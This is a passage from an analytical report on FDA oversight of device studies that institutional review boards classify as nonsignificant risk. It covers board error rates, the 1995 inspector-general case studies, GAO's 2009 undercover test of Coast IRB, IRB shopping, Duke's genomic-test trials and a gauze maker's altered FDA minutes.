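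The model needs only a small change to take account of the shared explanation. Suppose the sponsor's explanation reveals the hazard in half of all misclassified studies, and each board then has a 0.6 chance of catching the mistake. In the other half the explanation leaves the hazard out, and no board catches it. A single board still catches 30% of the mistakes overall, but the formula for *n* boards is now

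P = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^n)

| Number of boards | Chance of a catch if boards are independent | Chance of a catch if boards share the sponsor's omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

When boards all rely on the same incomplete explanation from the sponsor, no number of them can catch more than half of the mistakes. Going from three boards to ten raises the share of mistakes caught by about 31 percentage points if the boards are independent, but only about 3 if they share the same omissions. Better information from the sponsor would help more than adding boards.

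More boards also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent boards has a 5% chance of wrongly calling a harmless study SR, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. FDA can correct these mistakes, but the sponsor loses time.

### One board for every site

Until December 2016, federal law required a *local* board to review each clinical test of a device. Section 3056 of the 21st Century Cures Act removed that requirement, and FDA (2017) deleted the word "local" from its regulations the following June. According to FDA's proposed rule *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), device studies may now use one central board for all their sites but do not have to. The rule would require a single board for most multi-site research in the United States.

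In the formulas above, a central board reduces *n* to 1. For a study at ten hospitals, the chance of catching a misclassification would fall from 97% to 30% if the local boards were independent, but only from 50% to 30% if they shared the sponsor's omissions. In the second case, a central board that caught half of all misclassifications would do as well as ten ordinary boards. A central board might manage that if it reviewed enough device studies for its members to learn which test reports to demand. But if it relied on the sponsor's explanation as much as a local board does, the study would lose the other boards' reviews without getting a better one.

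FDA argued that when sites share a protocol, local reviews are unlikely to add protection beyond that of a single board with the right expertise. A single board may also be better able to see a pattern in safety reports from many sites. As evidence of efficiency, FDA cited a study of the National Cancer Institute's central board. After a major protocol change temporarily closed a trial, sites that used the central board took an average of less than 48 hours to reopen it, compared with 40.5 days at sites that used their own boards. This is good evidence that the central board was faster, but it doesn't show how well the board judged risk.

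FDA also argues that inspectors could examine the oversight of many sites by visiting one board. This would be especially useful for NSR studies, because a board's records are one of the few places where FDA can discover them.

Hospitals and universities have been reluctant to give up their own reviews. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a public-private partnership, found that they worried about the quality of a single board's review, its compliance with the rules and the loss of local knowledge. CTTI attributed this partly to institutions confusing their own responsibilities with the board's ethical review. The concern about quality is harder to dismiss for NSR studies, where the board's review replaces FDA's.

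The proposed single-board requirement would not cover NSR device studies. Hurley's *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule* lists studies under the abbreviated requirements among the proposed exceptions, for which FDA thought the benefits of a single board were unlikely to outweigh the burdens. FDA also declined to specify who should choose the board, because it knew of no difficulties that called for such a rule.

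The requirement is still not in force for industry trials. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reported in June that FDA would need formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year, to establish it. In December, CTTI's *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026) still described wider single-board requirements as "potential". The sponsor of an NSR study at ten hospitals can therefore submit it to ten boards or, if the hospitals agree, to one.

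## Federal inspectors' case studies of device trials

When a sponsor wrongly calls its study NSR, the only routine protection is an IRB that recognizes the mistake. FDA's training slides for IRBs describe them as the agency's "surrogate" for NSR studies. In April 1995, the Office of Inspector General, which audits FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), published case studies of four device trials in its report *Investigational Devices*. The case studies give some idea of how IRBs handled this role.

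### An inquiry into disguised sales

Bruce Burlington, who ran FDA's device center, had asked the inspectors to look into a different problem. FDA was considering changes to the IDE rules, and he wanted to know how often companies used a trial as cover for selling an unapproved device. *Manufacturer Abuse of IDE Regs to Market Devices*, an article in the device-industry newsletter The Gray Sheet, reported that agency staff feared the practice might be "pervasive".

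They had some reason to worry, because every extra patient could bring in money whether or not the trial needed the data. Manufacturers could charge for an investigational device to recover the cost of developing and testing it, which drug companies could do only in rare circumstances. The doctors running a trial could also charge patients for both the device and the procedure.

Burlington asked for data on SR studies, NSR studies and exempt studies of diagnostic devices, but the inspectors examined only SR studies. They chose their cases from FDA's database of 1,509 IDE applications, and the sponsor of an NSR study does not have to file one.

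The inspectors first dropped applications that FDA had denied (more than a third of the total), applications from before 1986, and applications for artificial eye lenses, which then had their own rules. They narrowed the rest to 30 files, including several that FDA had suggested. They then removed seven devices that FDA had previously cleared or approved for sale, because trial shipments would have been hard to tell from ordinary ones. They also removed seven single-site trials, because they expected disguised sales to be more common in larger trials. From the remaining 16, they picked four devices for different parts of the body. FDA had suggested one of them because it already suspected the manufacturer of commercializing the device.

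The inspectors kept the names of the devices confidential and referred to them by letter:

| Device | What it was | Size of the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Prosthesis with a chemical coating to promote bone growth | 9 sites, with up to 75 devices each |
| B | Orthopedic implant that makes bone grow between two bones | 10 institutions, with up to 240 patients in all |
| C | Device for eye surgery | 47 investigators |
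| D | Device for treating urinary obstructions | 11 sites, with up to 150 patients in all |

For each device, the inspectors read FDA's files and interviewed the manufacturer, some of the investigators and representatives of some of the boards. One manufacturer, on its lawyer's advice, refused to discuss its trial. The inspectors also collected board minutes, consent forms and shipping records, obtained one hospital's purchase orders, and accompanied FDA staff on audits of two investigators. This let them compare what investigators had told the boards with records that others had kept for different purposes.

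### Three boards in ten

Three of ten boards classified the study of device B as nonsignificant risk (NSR). FDA had approved a full application for that study, so the three boards were almost certainly wrong.

The three boards' mistake made no practical difference, because the sponsor had already treated the study as SR and applied to FDA. If the sponsor had called the study NSR and all ten boards had classified it as they actually did, seven would have objected and FDA would have heard about it. If the sponsor had run the study at just one of the ten hospitals, chosen at random, there would have been a 30% chance that the board accepted it as NSR. With three hospitals chosen at random, the chance that all three boards accepted it would have been 1 in 120.

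These odds are probably too favorable. A sponsor that wanted an NSR finding would have given every board an argument for one, and some of the seven might have accepted it. The sample is also very small. Even if the ten boards had been chosen at random from American boards judging similar devices, the true share making this mistake could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In interviews, the inspectors found that many boards were confused about what makes a study significant risk. Some considered only how much risk the new device added compared with approved devices. The inspectors used a new pacemaker to illustrate this error, but they did not count how many boards made this mistake or say whether it explained the three findings on device B.

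FDA rejected the first application for device A, partly because of concerns about the material used in it, even though the agency had already approved versions of the prosthesis without the coating. A board that considered only added risk would have looked at little besides the coating.

A confused board could have asked FDA for help, but the inspectors pointed out that a board will not ask if it believes its determination is correct.

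### "Nearly one-quarter"

The inspectors also cited an FDA study that found "nearly one-quarter" of the devices approved as NSR should have been SR. If so, FDA should have reviewed about one in four NSR studies, which it normally never hears about. This finding would measure how well the delegation works much more directly than the four case studies do. But the inspectors reported it in a single sentence, with no date, sample size or method, and that sentence is the only source for the figure.

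The inspectors elsewhere cite a March 1993 FDA committee report on the quality of data from device trials. According to The Gray Sheet's *CDRH Audit of Clinical Data in Device Applications*, a committee made up mostly of doctors from FDA's drug center reviewed 29 device submissions. It criticized the design and reporting of the trials, many of which it called "under-designed, even undesigned". The report is not the missing study, because it did not address whether boards had classified the trials correctly.

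FDA has no list of NSR studies, so it would help to know how it found the ones it checked. Its staff may have taken them from boards' files during inspections, or from companies' applications to market their devices. Boards that FDA inspected because of complaints would probably have made more errors than most. Marketing applications would leave out devices that companies had abandoned, with an unknown effect on the result. FDA's reviewers must also have decided what the right answers were. Because the rule does not define "serious", some of the supposed errors may have been cases on which competent reviewers would disagree.

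The figure also doesn't give the share of SR studies that escaped FDA review. Suppose boards approved 100 studies as NSR and 24 of them should have been SR. If sponsors sent another 216 SR studies to FDA, then 24 of 240 SR studies escaped review, or 10%. If sponsors sent only 24 others, half escaped. The error rate among NSR findings is 24% in both cases.

For the same reason, the three boards in ten that got device B wrong do not confirm FDA's figure of a quarter, though the two are close. The 30% is the share of boards that misjudged one SR study, whereas FDA's figure is the share of NSR findings that were wrong. Unlike the 30%, FDA's figure depends heavily on how many of the studies the boards reviewed were truly NSR.

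Kahan could be right that most of these decisions are straightforward even if FDA's figure was accurate, because about three-quarters of the nonsignificant-risk (NSR) findings would have been correct. The mistakes might have been concentrated among unfamiliar devices.

### Thirty-seven reported, 264 implanted

The inspectors had much firmer evidence on where boards get their information. They found that boards generally relied on the investigator alone, and sometimes on the manufacturer.

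In the trial of device A, one investigator stated in an annual report to the board that 37 components had been used. The inspectors were tracking one of the device's three types of component, and most operations needed only one of that type. They checked the report against the hospital's purchase orders, which were usually dated the day of surgery or a day or two later, and found that the investigator and colleagues had implanted 264 components in 258 patients. The limit at that hospital was 50 to 75 implants, but the board had only the investigator's figure and continued to approve the study.

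The manufacturer had also given FDA the figure of 37. It reported that 284 components had been implanted nationwide, although it had shipped 1,319. The manufacturer said surgeons needed a range of sizes on hand, which could explain many of the extra shipments but not the purchase orders. Correcting this one investigator's figure would raise the national total from 284 to 511.

The inspectors could not tell why the investigator or the manufacturer had reported only 37 patients. These might have been the first patients, the only ones who met the trial's entry criteria, or a group that someone had selected. If someone had selected the patients who did best, FDA would have judged the device on misleadingly good results.

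In the trial of device D, an investigator told the board that no patient had received the device. The manufacturer's reports showed three implants at that hospital, one of them after the investigator had told the board that the study was closed.

Boards also failed to check whether investigators obeyed them. One board suspended an investigator's study of device A until it received an overdue annual report, and the investigator implanted 15 more devices during the six-week suspension. Another board approved a study of device B on condition that the investigator change the consent form. The investigator agreed but did not make the changes, and the board did not follow up. A second investigator for device B moved to another city without telling the board, which found out when a patient came to a hospital clinic with pain around the implant.

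Some of this was probably confusion rather than deceit. Of 20 investigators interviewed, 12 thought the hospital was responsible for tracking the devices, although the IDE rules make the investigator responsible. One investigator in the trial of device B told FDA auditors that the hospital had the tracking records, but the hospital had never kept any. Shipments of device C exceeded the reported cases by as many as 100 per investigator. One investigator said surgeons sometimes opened a device without using it, but nobody had kept records that could show whether this explained the gap.

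All four studies had FDA approval, so they also show that FDA review does not remove the dependence on what investigators report. The figure of 37 misled FDA as much as it misled the board. The inspectors found the discrepancy because they could compare the figure with a second set of records. That comparison would be harder in an NSR study, which leaves fewer records.

A board making a risk determination is in an even weaker position. A false patient count conflicts with purchase orders in the same hospital, but if a sponsor leaves a failed laboratory test out of its explanation, the only record of the failure may be in the company's own files. The inspectors did not find a sponsor doing this to obtain an NSR determination. However, the 1993 FDA committee found that companies had failed to report all adverse reactions in submissions to FDA itself for two types of device.

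Consent records were also unreliable, although proof of consent is the only record that the investigator in an NSR study must keep. One investigator for device C said that every patient had given informed consent to the research, but an assistant said the patients had not, and the files contained only ordinary surgical release forms. Two investigators for device C sometimes asked for consent only after the operation.

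### Four trials that the inspectors did not choose at random

The HHS Office of Inspector General acknowledged that four case studies could not establish how widespread these problems were, but concluded that they cast "reasonable doubt" on the reliability of the oversight system. That seems fair, because case studies can show that a safeguard sometimes fails and how, and the purchase orders showed both.

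The inspectors found at least one problem at 11 of the 20 sites they examined. This 55% rate does not represent device trials in general, because the selection favored trials in which the inspectors or FDA expected trouble. The problems ranged from a consent form that did not say whom to contact with questions to more than 200 unreported implants. The inspectors would have missed any problem that left no trace in the records or interviews, so the sites with no recorded problem may still have had some.

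The study offers much less evidence on the NSR route itself: one device that three boards misclassified, the inspectors' general impression from interviews, and FDA's unexplained figure. The inspectors did not report that any patient was harmed because a board misjudged a study's risk, but they were unlikely to find such a case in four studies that FDA had already reviewed. The evidence is also more than three decades old and predates FDA's 1998 and 2006 revisions to its guidance on risk determinations.

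### FDA's reply and later reviews

FDA's commissioner replied in a memorandum dated April 14, 1995, which the inspectors printed as an appendix. The commissioner noted the evaluation's "limited scope" but said that FDA took the findings seriously and might act against individual sponsors if there was enough evidence of misconduct. The commissioner also accepted an "apparent need to enhance the training" of investigators and boards, and said that the agency might consider other measures, particularly to keep track of devices.

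The memorandum did not mention risk determinations, so it neither confirmed nor disputed the one-quarter figure. This is weak evidence that the figure was accurate, since FDA would probably have objected if the inspectors had cited an embarrassing FDA study that was never done.

The inspectors made no recommendations, as BioCentury's *Report card faults institutional review boards* (1995) pointed out. At the time, industry and some policy analysts wanted FDA to rely more on review boards.

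Three years later, FDA's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 1998* (1998), from the device center, acknowledged that many boards still needed a better understanding of how device trials differ from drug trials. FDA responded by taking part in more seminars and workshops for boards and directing them to its website. Investigators also continued to depart from their protocols. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Clinical Investigator Oversight Weak On Recruitment Tactics, OIG Report* (2000) reported that, by the inspector general's count, 83 of the device center's 107 official actions in fiscal years 1994 to 1999 cited protocol violations. That count covers only cases in which FDA had already decided to act, so it does not show how common violations were.

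Nobody appears to have repeated FDA's measurement of wrong NSR findings. The HHS Office of Inspector General next examined how FDA handled applications, in *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Processes to Review Medical Device Submissions*. For a later report on review boards, it spoke with representatives of about 75 boards but did not audit any. *Scientific Research* (1996), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reviewed protections for research subjects but left out FDA's device center. It concluded that little data directly measured how well the rules worked. In January 2023, GAO reported that federal agencies had not examined how effective review boards were.

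FDA inspected 96 institutional review boards in fiscal 2024 and recorded formal observations at 17 of them. FDA's summaries of such inspections list boards that made no risk determination. An inspector can find a missing determination by reading the minutes, but would have to reassess the study's risk to find a wrong one.

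## The 2009 undercover test of review boards

The four trials that the inspectors studied already had FDA approval, so they could not show how a review board handles a dangerous device unknown to FDA. Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO tested this by sending three boards a study of a fictitious device. A House subcommittee had asked for the test after investigating a board that let a trial of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud. Kutz (2009), the head of GAO's special investigations, presented the results to the subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

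### An invented company and a liter of gel

The investigators, who had no medical expertise, created a company with a website, a cell phone number and a mailbox for an office. Katsnelson's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* gives the company's name as Device Med-Systems. Its only product was Adhesiabloc, a gel that was supposed to prevent adhesions, the bands of scar tissue that can form after abdominal surgery.

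The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing transcript, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), describes the study. After a woman's operation, while the surgeon was out of the room, someone else would put a full liter of the gel into her abdomen. A second operation about 20 weeks later would show whether it had worked. The active ingredient, propylene glycol, made up 2.5% of the gel, and the protocol did not identify the rest. The investigators had copied the format of a real protocol from FDA's website and invented the ingredients.

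The gel matched several examples on FDA's list of significant-risk devices. The investigators also forged a résumé and a Virginia medical license for the doctor in charge. They dated the license 1990. Virginia doctors have to renew their licenses every two years, so even a genuine one would have expired long before the test.

They then searched online for independent IRBs, private boards that do not belong to the organizations whose research they review. They chose three that asked for relatively little initial paperwork and told them by e-mail that they were shopping for a board.

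### One approval and two refusals

Coast IRB, a company in Colorado Springs, conditionally approved the study on October 30, 2008. It asked for minor edits, mainly to lower the consent form to a fifth-grade reading level. A week later its board voted 7–0 to give final approval. In the minutes, the board called the gel "probably very safe". The protocol mentioned animal studies, but Coast never asked to see them.

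The second board did ask for the animal results, and noted that the protocol gave no evidence of quality control for sterility. Its manager thought the submission too poor to pass on to the members. The third board asked who made the gel, where the operations would take place and who would take the biopsies. It also requested the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. A member later said that the board had voted unanimously to reject the study. The investigators could not answer the two boards' questions and withdrew the protocol from both.

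After the undercover work ended, GAO interviewed people at these two boards. One called the protocol "junk", and another called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The written questions are better evidence of careful review than these remarks, because the boards sent them while they still thought the company was real. Kutz noted that GAO had not verified the two boards' claims about the gel's dangers.

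### A false clearance and a missing risk determination

Coast made two mistakes. The first was to believe GAO's false claim that the gel already had 510(k) clearance, which GAO backed with a fake clearance number. A quick search of FDA's online database would have found no such clearance, but Coast didn't look, and its minutes state that "risk assessment is not required".

That conclusion might have been correct if the claim had been true. Federal regulations exempt a study of a cleared device from the IDE rules if the study uses the device for the purpose that FDA cleared. Coast therefore made no risk determination, rather than weighing the gel's risks and wrongly deciding that the study was NSR.

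Coast's second mistake was to judge the gel safe enough to test on people. A board has to make that judgment even when a device is exempt. The board's main reviewer, an obstetrician-gynecologist, wondered whether the clearance claim was accurate, but nobody asked FDA. According to the subcommittee's chairman, the reviewer told the other members by e-mail that a lack of FDA approval would not affect his recommendation. The board's chair relied on that recommendation and later told the subcommittee that she had not read the full protocol.

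Checking the clearance would therefore probably not have changed the reviewer's mind about approving the study, but it would have required the board to make a risk determination. Nobody can know what the board would have decided, though a reviewer who thought a liter of mostly unidentified gel "probably very safe" might well have called the study NSR.

The false clearance also makes the three boards harder to compare. Kutz testified that GAO had described the gel as significant risk and had given a clearance number to "the one IRB". GAO apparently did not tell the two boards that refused that FDA had cleared the device. That false claim, rather than how carefully each board worked, may explain some of the difference between their answers and Coast's.

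GAO's fake sponsor admitted that the device was significant risk and then gave Coast a reason to ignore the question. GAO therefore also did not test the situation that matters most for NSR studies, in which a sponsor argues that a dangerous study is NSR and the board has to recognize that the argument is wrong.

### Could the study have started?

Kutz testified that a real company with Coast's approval could have begun testing the gel on people. A footnote on SR devices in the same testimony contradicts this, and FDA's witness, Joanne Less, correctly told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the study could not lawfully have begun without FDA's approval. Kutz defended his claim at the hearing by saying that the study involved no federal money, but the IDE rules apply regardless of funding.

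Kutz had a point in practice. Less conceded that FDA would not necessarily know if a sponsor failed to report a board's SR finding, and a company willing to forge a clearance would be unlikely to file an honest application. FDA's approval protects patients when the sponsor knows that the study is SR and obeys the rules. If the sponsor is lying or believes that its device is exempt, the board may be the only one able to stop the study.

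### Coast's defense and its closure

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the subcommittee that his company was the victim of an "elaborate scheme". He accused GAO of mail fraud, wire fraud and forging a medical license, and said Coast had spent more than $100,000 defending itself and would have to lay off at least five people. In a press release that Applied Clinical Trials published, Coast added that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm.

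This defense is partly fair, since none of the three boards questioned the forged résumé or license. Dueber also said that FDA's rules did not require boards to check credentials. But Coast could have stopped the study without discovering the fraud, as the other two boards did, by asking for evidence that any honest sponsor of such a gel should have had.

Dueber said that Coast had never before received a fraudulent study, but it had little way of knowing because it had not been checking licenses, companies or clearances. After the subcommittee wrote to Coast in February 2009, a team there took only three or four hours to find that the company, the license and the phone numbers were false. The federal inspectors had also found in their case studies that real investigators sometimes give boards false figures, intentionally or not.

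Coast also defended the gel with a toxicology report it had commissioned, which found no sound scientific basis for calling the ingredients unsafe at the planned dose. This is much weaker than evidence that the gel was safe, and the protocol did not identify most of what was in it. The report was ready only the day before the hearing, and the board had no such report when it voted.

FDA sent Coast a warning letter on April 14, 2009. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) lists five violations from the letter, including Coast's failure to decide whether the IDE rules applied and to make a risk determination. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new subjects into existing ones. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), the company was overseeing about 300 active studies by some 3,000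 investigators. FDA had no specific knowledge that any of these studies lacked adequate protections and called its action precautionary.

Several large customers then left, and Coast decided to close. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported that Coast planned to transfer its trials to other accredited boards.

FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) records that the agency had already inspected Coast four times, most recently in July 2007 after a complaint. FDA found that Coast's previous chief executive had assigned an expedited review to someone with only a high school education. Coast submitted a plan to correct the problem, and it approved the gel about seven months after that first warning letter. Less explained that inspectors usually follow two or three studies through a board's files. This is a reasonable way to check procedures, but it is unlikely to catch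 a badly judged study among hundreds.

### How much three boards can show

One approval from three boards is very weak evidence of how often boards make this mistake. Even if GAO had picked the three at random, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1% to 91%. GAO instead picked boards with light paperwork, and Kutz testified that Coast had also attracted attention by offering a discount coupon. The sample therefore probably favored lax boards, though two of the three still refused.

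The protocol was also unusually bad, with a researcher unknown to the boards pouring an unidentified liquid into patients, so refusing it was a fairly easy test. A board that refused it may still miss the danger in a well-written study of a new catheter. GAO sent no sound protocol for comparison, so the test cannot show whether the stricter boards also reject good research. Kutz told the subcommittee that he did not know whether the results were isolated cases or "the tip of the iceberg."

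One approval was enough for GAO to show that a working board, with doctors among its members and hundreds of studies under its oversight, could approve a study like this one without making the determination that the rules require.

### Boards that compete for customers

GAO's investigators also set up a board, Maryland House, to see whether researchers would use it. Its president was a three-legged dog called Trooper. They registered the board with HHS through an online form, advertised it as "HHS approved" and promised "Fast Approval!" Five companies inquired, and a sixth submitted a protocol, hoping to add one of its clinics to an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery. When asked why the company had chosen Maryland House, a research coordinator mentioned the low price and quick turnaround.

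That trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have approved the new site without registering with anyone. Boards that review FDA-regulated devices have had to register since July 2009, but registration would not have exposed Maryland House because HHS did not check whether the information was true. Each month, three employees handled about 300 registrations and about 300 applications for the "assurances" that researchers need to apply for federal funds. HHS also gave an assurance to GAO's fake device company, with Maryland House as its board. People at one of the real boards that refused the gel said the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible.

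The inquiries show that some customers choose a board for its speed and price. Commercial boards have a reason to oblige them, because the sponsor pays for the review and can take its next study elsewhere. Coast advertised rapid turnaround and sent coupons for a free review worth $1,300, inviting researchers to "coast through your next study". Boards earned far more from studies with hundreds of sites.

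Representative Edward Markey calculated from records Coast had supplied that its board had approved all 356 protocols it considered over five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Dueber replied that Coast had approved more studies than that, said the figures might come from its audits, and promised a full list. The single dissent is harder to explain than the perfect approval rate. Many boards demand changes until a study is acceptable, so approving every study would not by itself prove that a board was lax.

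Dueber argued that Coast's reviewers were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's earnings. This may have weakened the incentive, but the company still chose the reviewers and evaluated them every year. The two boards that refused the gel were also commercial, so a board paid by sponsors can still review carefully. Paul Goebel, a former FDA official who later worked for a large independent board, told Katsnelson that a small number of such boards were very careful, while others offered quick turnaround and took applicants at their word. Reputation also matters to a commercial board. Coast lost its customers within weeks of the scandal, but the scandal happened only because of an undercover operation.

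### The rule that FDA dropped

"IRB shopping" usually means that a sponsor gets an unfavorable response from one board and moves to another without mentioning the first, rather than simply looking for a cheap board. In 1998 the HHS inspector general reported having heard of "a few situations" like this and recommended requiring sponsors and investigators to disclose earlier reviews. The inspector general objected only to hiding the earlier review from the second board, not to seeking a second opinion.

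Sponsors can undo the advantage of having many boards by shopping among them for an approval. Suppose each board independently has a one-in-three chance of accepting a misclassified study. If the study has to run at three hospitals, each with its own board, the chance that all three accept it is (1/3)³, or about 4%. If the sponsor needs only one approval and can try up to three boards, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

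GAO's experience shows how easily a sponsor can withdraw a device before a board makes an SR finding that the sponsor would have to report to FDA. The second board's manager never presented the gel to the members, and GAO withdrew it from both boards before they reviewed it further.

In its March 2002 advance notice *Institutional Review Boards*, FDA asked for comments on whether to require sponsors to disclose earlier board decisions. It wanted to know how common board shopping was and whether sponsors should reveal every earlier decision or only unfavorable ones. FDA saw a risk that a board would defer to a well-known institution's decision even if it was poor. It also doubted that it could enforce the rule, because it would not normally know about the first review.

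FDA received 55 comments and withdrew the proposal in January 2006. Most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and did not think it was a significant problem, according to FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006). Many worried that exchanging information among boards would create work, especially for studies with many sites, and cause delays. The HHS office that oversees federally funded research had no reason to believe that shopping was happening regularly in the studies it covered. FDA concluded that shopping either did not occur or was not a big enough problem to justify a rule.

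The worries about workload were reasonable, but the comments are poor evidence that shopping was rare. Review boards would have little first-hand knowledge of shopping even if it were common, because the first board sees only that a sponsor has withdrawn and the second does not know that there was a first. The HHS office does not oversee privately funded device studies, so its view was of little help with those. There is also no good evidence that shopping was common. The inspector general offered no estimate, and *Under scrutiny*, an article on the 2002 proposal, described the evidence as anecdotal.

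Coast cited the withdrawal in its advertising. In a coupon, it wrongly told researchers that FDA had removed a ban on shopping and invited them to try Coast and another board at the same time. Dueber told the subcommittee that the coupon predated him, that Coast no longer used it, and that shopping was a real problem that the industry needed a shared database to address.

A disclosure rule would not have stopped GAO's fictitious sponsor, which lied about the clearance and could have lied about earlier reviews too. It would help more with an honest but optimistic sponsor who attributes one board's objections to excessive caution. The next board would receive those objections along with the sponsor's explanation, and could also ask for the animal results.

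## Trials whose need for FDA approval was missed or avoided

GAO's gel was fictitious, but real patients have taken part in studies that went ahead without required FDA approval. A review board at Duke University wrongly decided that three cancer trials did not need FDA approval. A small company that makes surgical gauze gave altered FDA documents to a review board that had become suspicious. The bone-cement maker Norian and its parent company, Synthes, avoided the whole review process, and three patients died.

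### Duke's chemotherapy trials

In 2007 and 2008, researchers at Duke started three trials in which a laboratory test helped choose each patient's chemotherapy. The test measured which genes were active in a tumor. The researchers believed certain patterns of activity, which they called signatures, could predict which drugs would work. One of the trials listed in the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) used the test to choose drugs for patients with early-stage breast cancer before surgery.

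FDA treats a test like this as a medical device when doctors use it to choose a treatment, so each trial needed a risk determination. Duke's review board decided that the trials did not pose significant risk, because every patient would get a "standard of care" treatment whatever the test showed.

Goldberg and Baggerly (2012), writing in the newsletter The Cancer Letter, pieced this history together from records FDA released after a freedom of information request. Baggerly, a biostatistician at MD Anderson Cancer Center, had helped expose the errors in Duke's science, so he was not a neutral observer. But FDA's inspectors recorded the most damaging admissions from the board itself.

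The board's argument has some merit, because FDA does not count the risks of care that a patient would have had anyway, as with the sensor pad tried during spinal surgery. The Duke patients would have had chemotherapy and its side effects even without the trial. However, the Duke test helped decide which drug a patient got, while the pad did not change the operation.

Baggerly illustrated the difference with a rough example of two standard drugs, each the better choice for half of all patients. If doctors choose at random, 50 patients in 100 get the drug that suits them better. The Duke researchers hoped to raise this to about 75, but a test whose predictions were reversed could lower it to 25, even though all 100 patients would still receive standard care.

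So the board's argument holds only if a bad test can do no worse than chance, but experimental devices sometimes do harm where people expected a benefit. Ordinary urinary catheters, for example, are on FDA's NSR list, and early studies suggested that adding silver would help prevent bacteria in the urine. But in the largest trial of a silver device up to that time, Riley, Classen and colleagues (1995) found that men with the silver catheters had bacteria in their urine significantly more often.

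The mistake at Duke began to surface when the researchers extended one of the trials to other hospitals. Western IRB, an independent board, reviewed that trial and found that the test was a significant-risk device. The danger followed from the trial's design, which both boards could read. Duke's board had the information it needed but reasoned badly about it, so a second review could help.

Anil Potti, the trial's lead investigator, then asked FDA for advice. FDA received his inquiry on August 5, 2009, when the trial was already under way, and answered on October 7. Its device center considered the trial a significant-risk study and gave four reasons, including doubt that the researchers had validated the test well enough. The trial needed FDA's approval whichever center led the review, but because it combined a test with drugs, the device center thought FDA's drug center should lead and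 the researchers needed to file an investigational new drug application, the drug equivalent of an IDE application.

In a reply dated December 22, Potti described changes to the trial's use of one drug, pemetrexed, and asked whether FDA still required an application, but he did not explicitly address the test's validation. Duke's board believed he had sent the letter, but FDA has no record of receiving it and first saw it during a 2011 inspection. After a couple of months without an answer, the board "assumed that no news meant good news" and allowed enrollment to continue in February or March 2010.

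This looks like a misunderstanding of the rule that a full application is considered approved if FDA does not respond within 30 days. A letter asking whether an application is necessary does not start the 30-day period, even if FDA receives it. The board also relied on the investigator to communicate with FDA, and one call to the agency would probably have revealed that the letter was missing.

The trials ended for other reasons. In September 2009, Baggerly and his colleague Kevin Coombes published objections to the science behind the signatures. Duke suspended the trials in October, then announced in January 2010 that they would reopen. According to the *Duke Scandal Timeline*, 31 biostatisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute about the prediction models. Duke suspended the trials again in July, after The Cancer Letter reported that Potti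 had misstated his credentials. It closed them permanently in November. Journals retracted the papers on which the trials were based.

When FDA inspectors came to Duke in early 2011, the board told them it now realized that "the device does pose significant risk" and that someone should have filed for an IDE. The researchers had less excuse than the board for not knowing the rules, because their group had asked FDA about a different signature in 2006.

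The extent of the harm from the trials is unclear. By January 2012, Duke had settled 11 malpractice claims over them, and The Cancer Letter (2015) later reported a settlement with Potti's patients, but settlements do not prove that the test gave anyone the wrong drug. If a patient did get the wrong drug, the tumor would have kept growing. Tumors often do so under standard chemotherapy, so a doctor would have had little reason to blame a device. The duty to report unanticipated harm would therefore probably not have led to a report.

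FDA imposed no sanctions on Duke. Goldberg thought the agency was probably lenient because Duke had already forced Potti out. Duke had allowed its genomics trials to run under different oversight rules from its other clinical trials. It later standardized the rules so that an individual investigator would no longer control communication with FDA. The Institute of Medicine's *Gene Expression–Based Tests*, an appendix to its report, notes that the committee advised researchers to discuss a candidate test with FDA before validating it. Following that advice at Duke would have involved FDA before the first patient enrolled.

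### Altered minutes for a surgical gauze

United Health Products, a small New Jersey company, makes CelluSTAT, an absorbable gauze that helps control bleeding during surgery. The company tested it on surgical patients at two sites, mainly in 2019, without an IDE.

The board that reviewed the study, WCG IRB, suspected a significant risk and repeatedly asked the company for proof that FDA considered the study NSR. According to FDA's warning letter *United Health Products, Inc* (2025), the company responded with written feedback from FDA and meeting minutes, both of which it had altered. It had removed references to a future IDE application and added language suggesting that FDA agreed the study was NSR. It also forwarded FDA's cover email, which made the minutes look official. The board relied on these documents and approved the study.

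FDA considers absorbable products of this kind significant-risk devices because the body absorbs them internally. The company replied that it had misunderstood its discussions with FDA and the difference between SR and NSR studies. It said the changes to the minutes were its own revisions, which it had emailed to the agency informally. FDA found no record of that email. The company also did not explain why it had inserted "NSR" into the study's name in the other document, which is difficult to attribute to a misunderstanding about a meeting.

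WCG IRB did much better than Coast, the board that approved GAO's fictitious study, because it recognized the danger and kept asking. Its mistake was to rely on the sponsor, which most wanted a particular answer, for FDA's opinion. Coast could have checked the false claim of FDA clearance in a public database. A risk determination is harder to look up, so a board in WCG's position has to ask FDA, whose formal letter is much better evidence than minutes from the sponsor.

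The alteration came to light because the company had applied for premarket approval to sell the gauze. An FDA inspector spent nearly two weeks at the company in September and October 2024 to check the study behind the application. Patients' participation in the study had ended about five years earlier.

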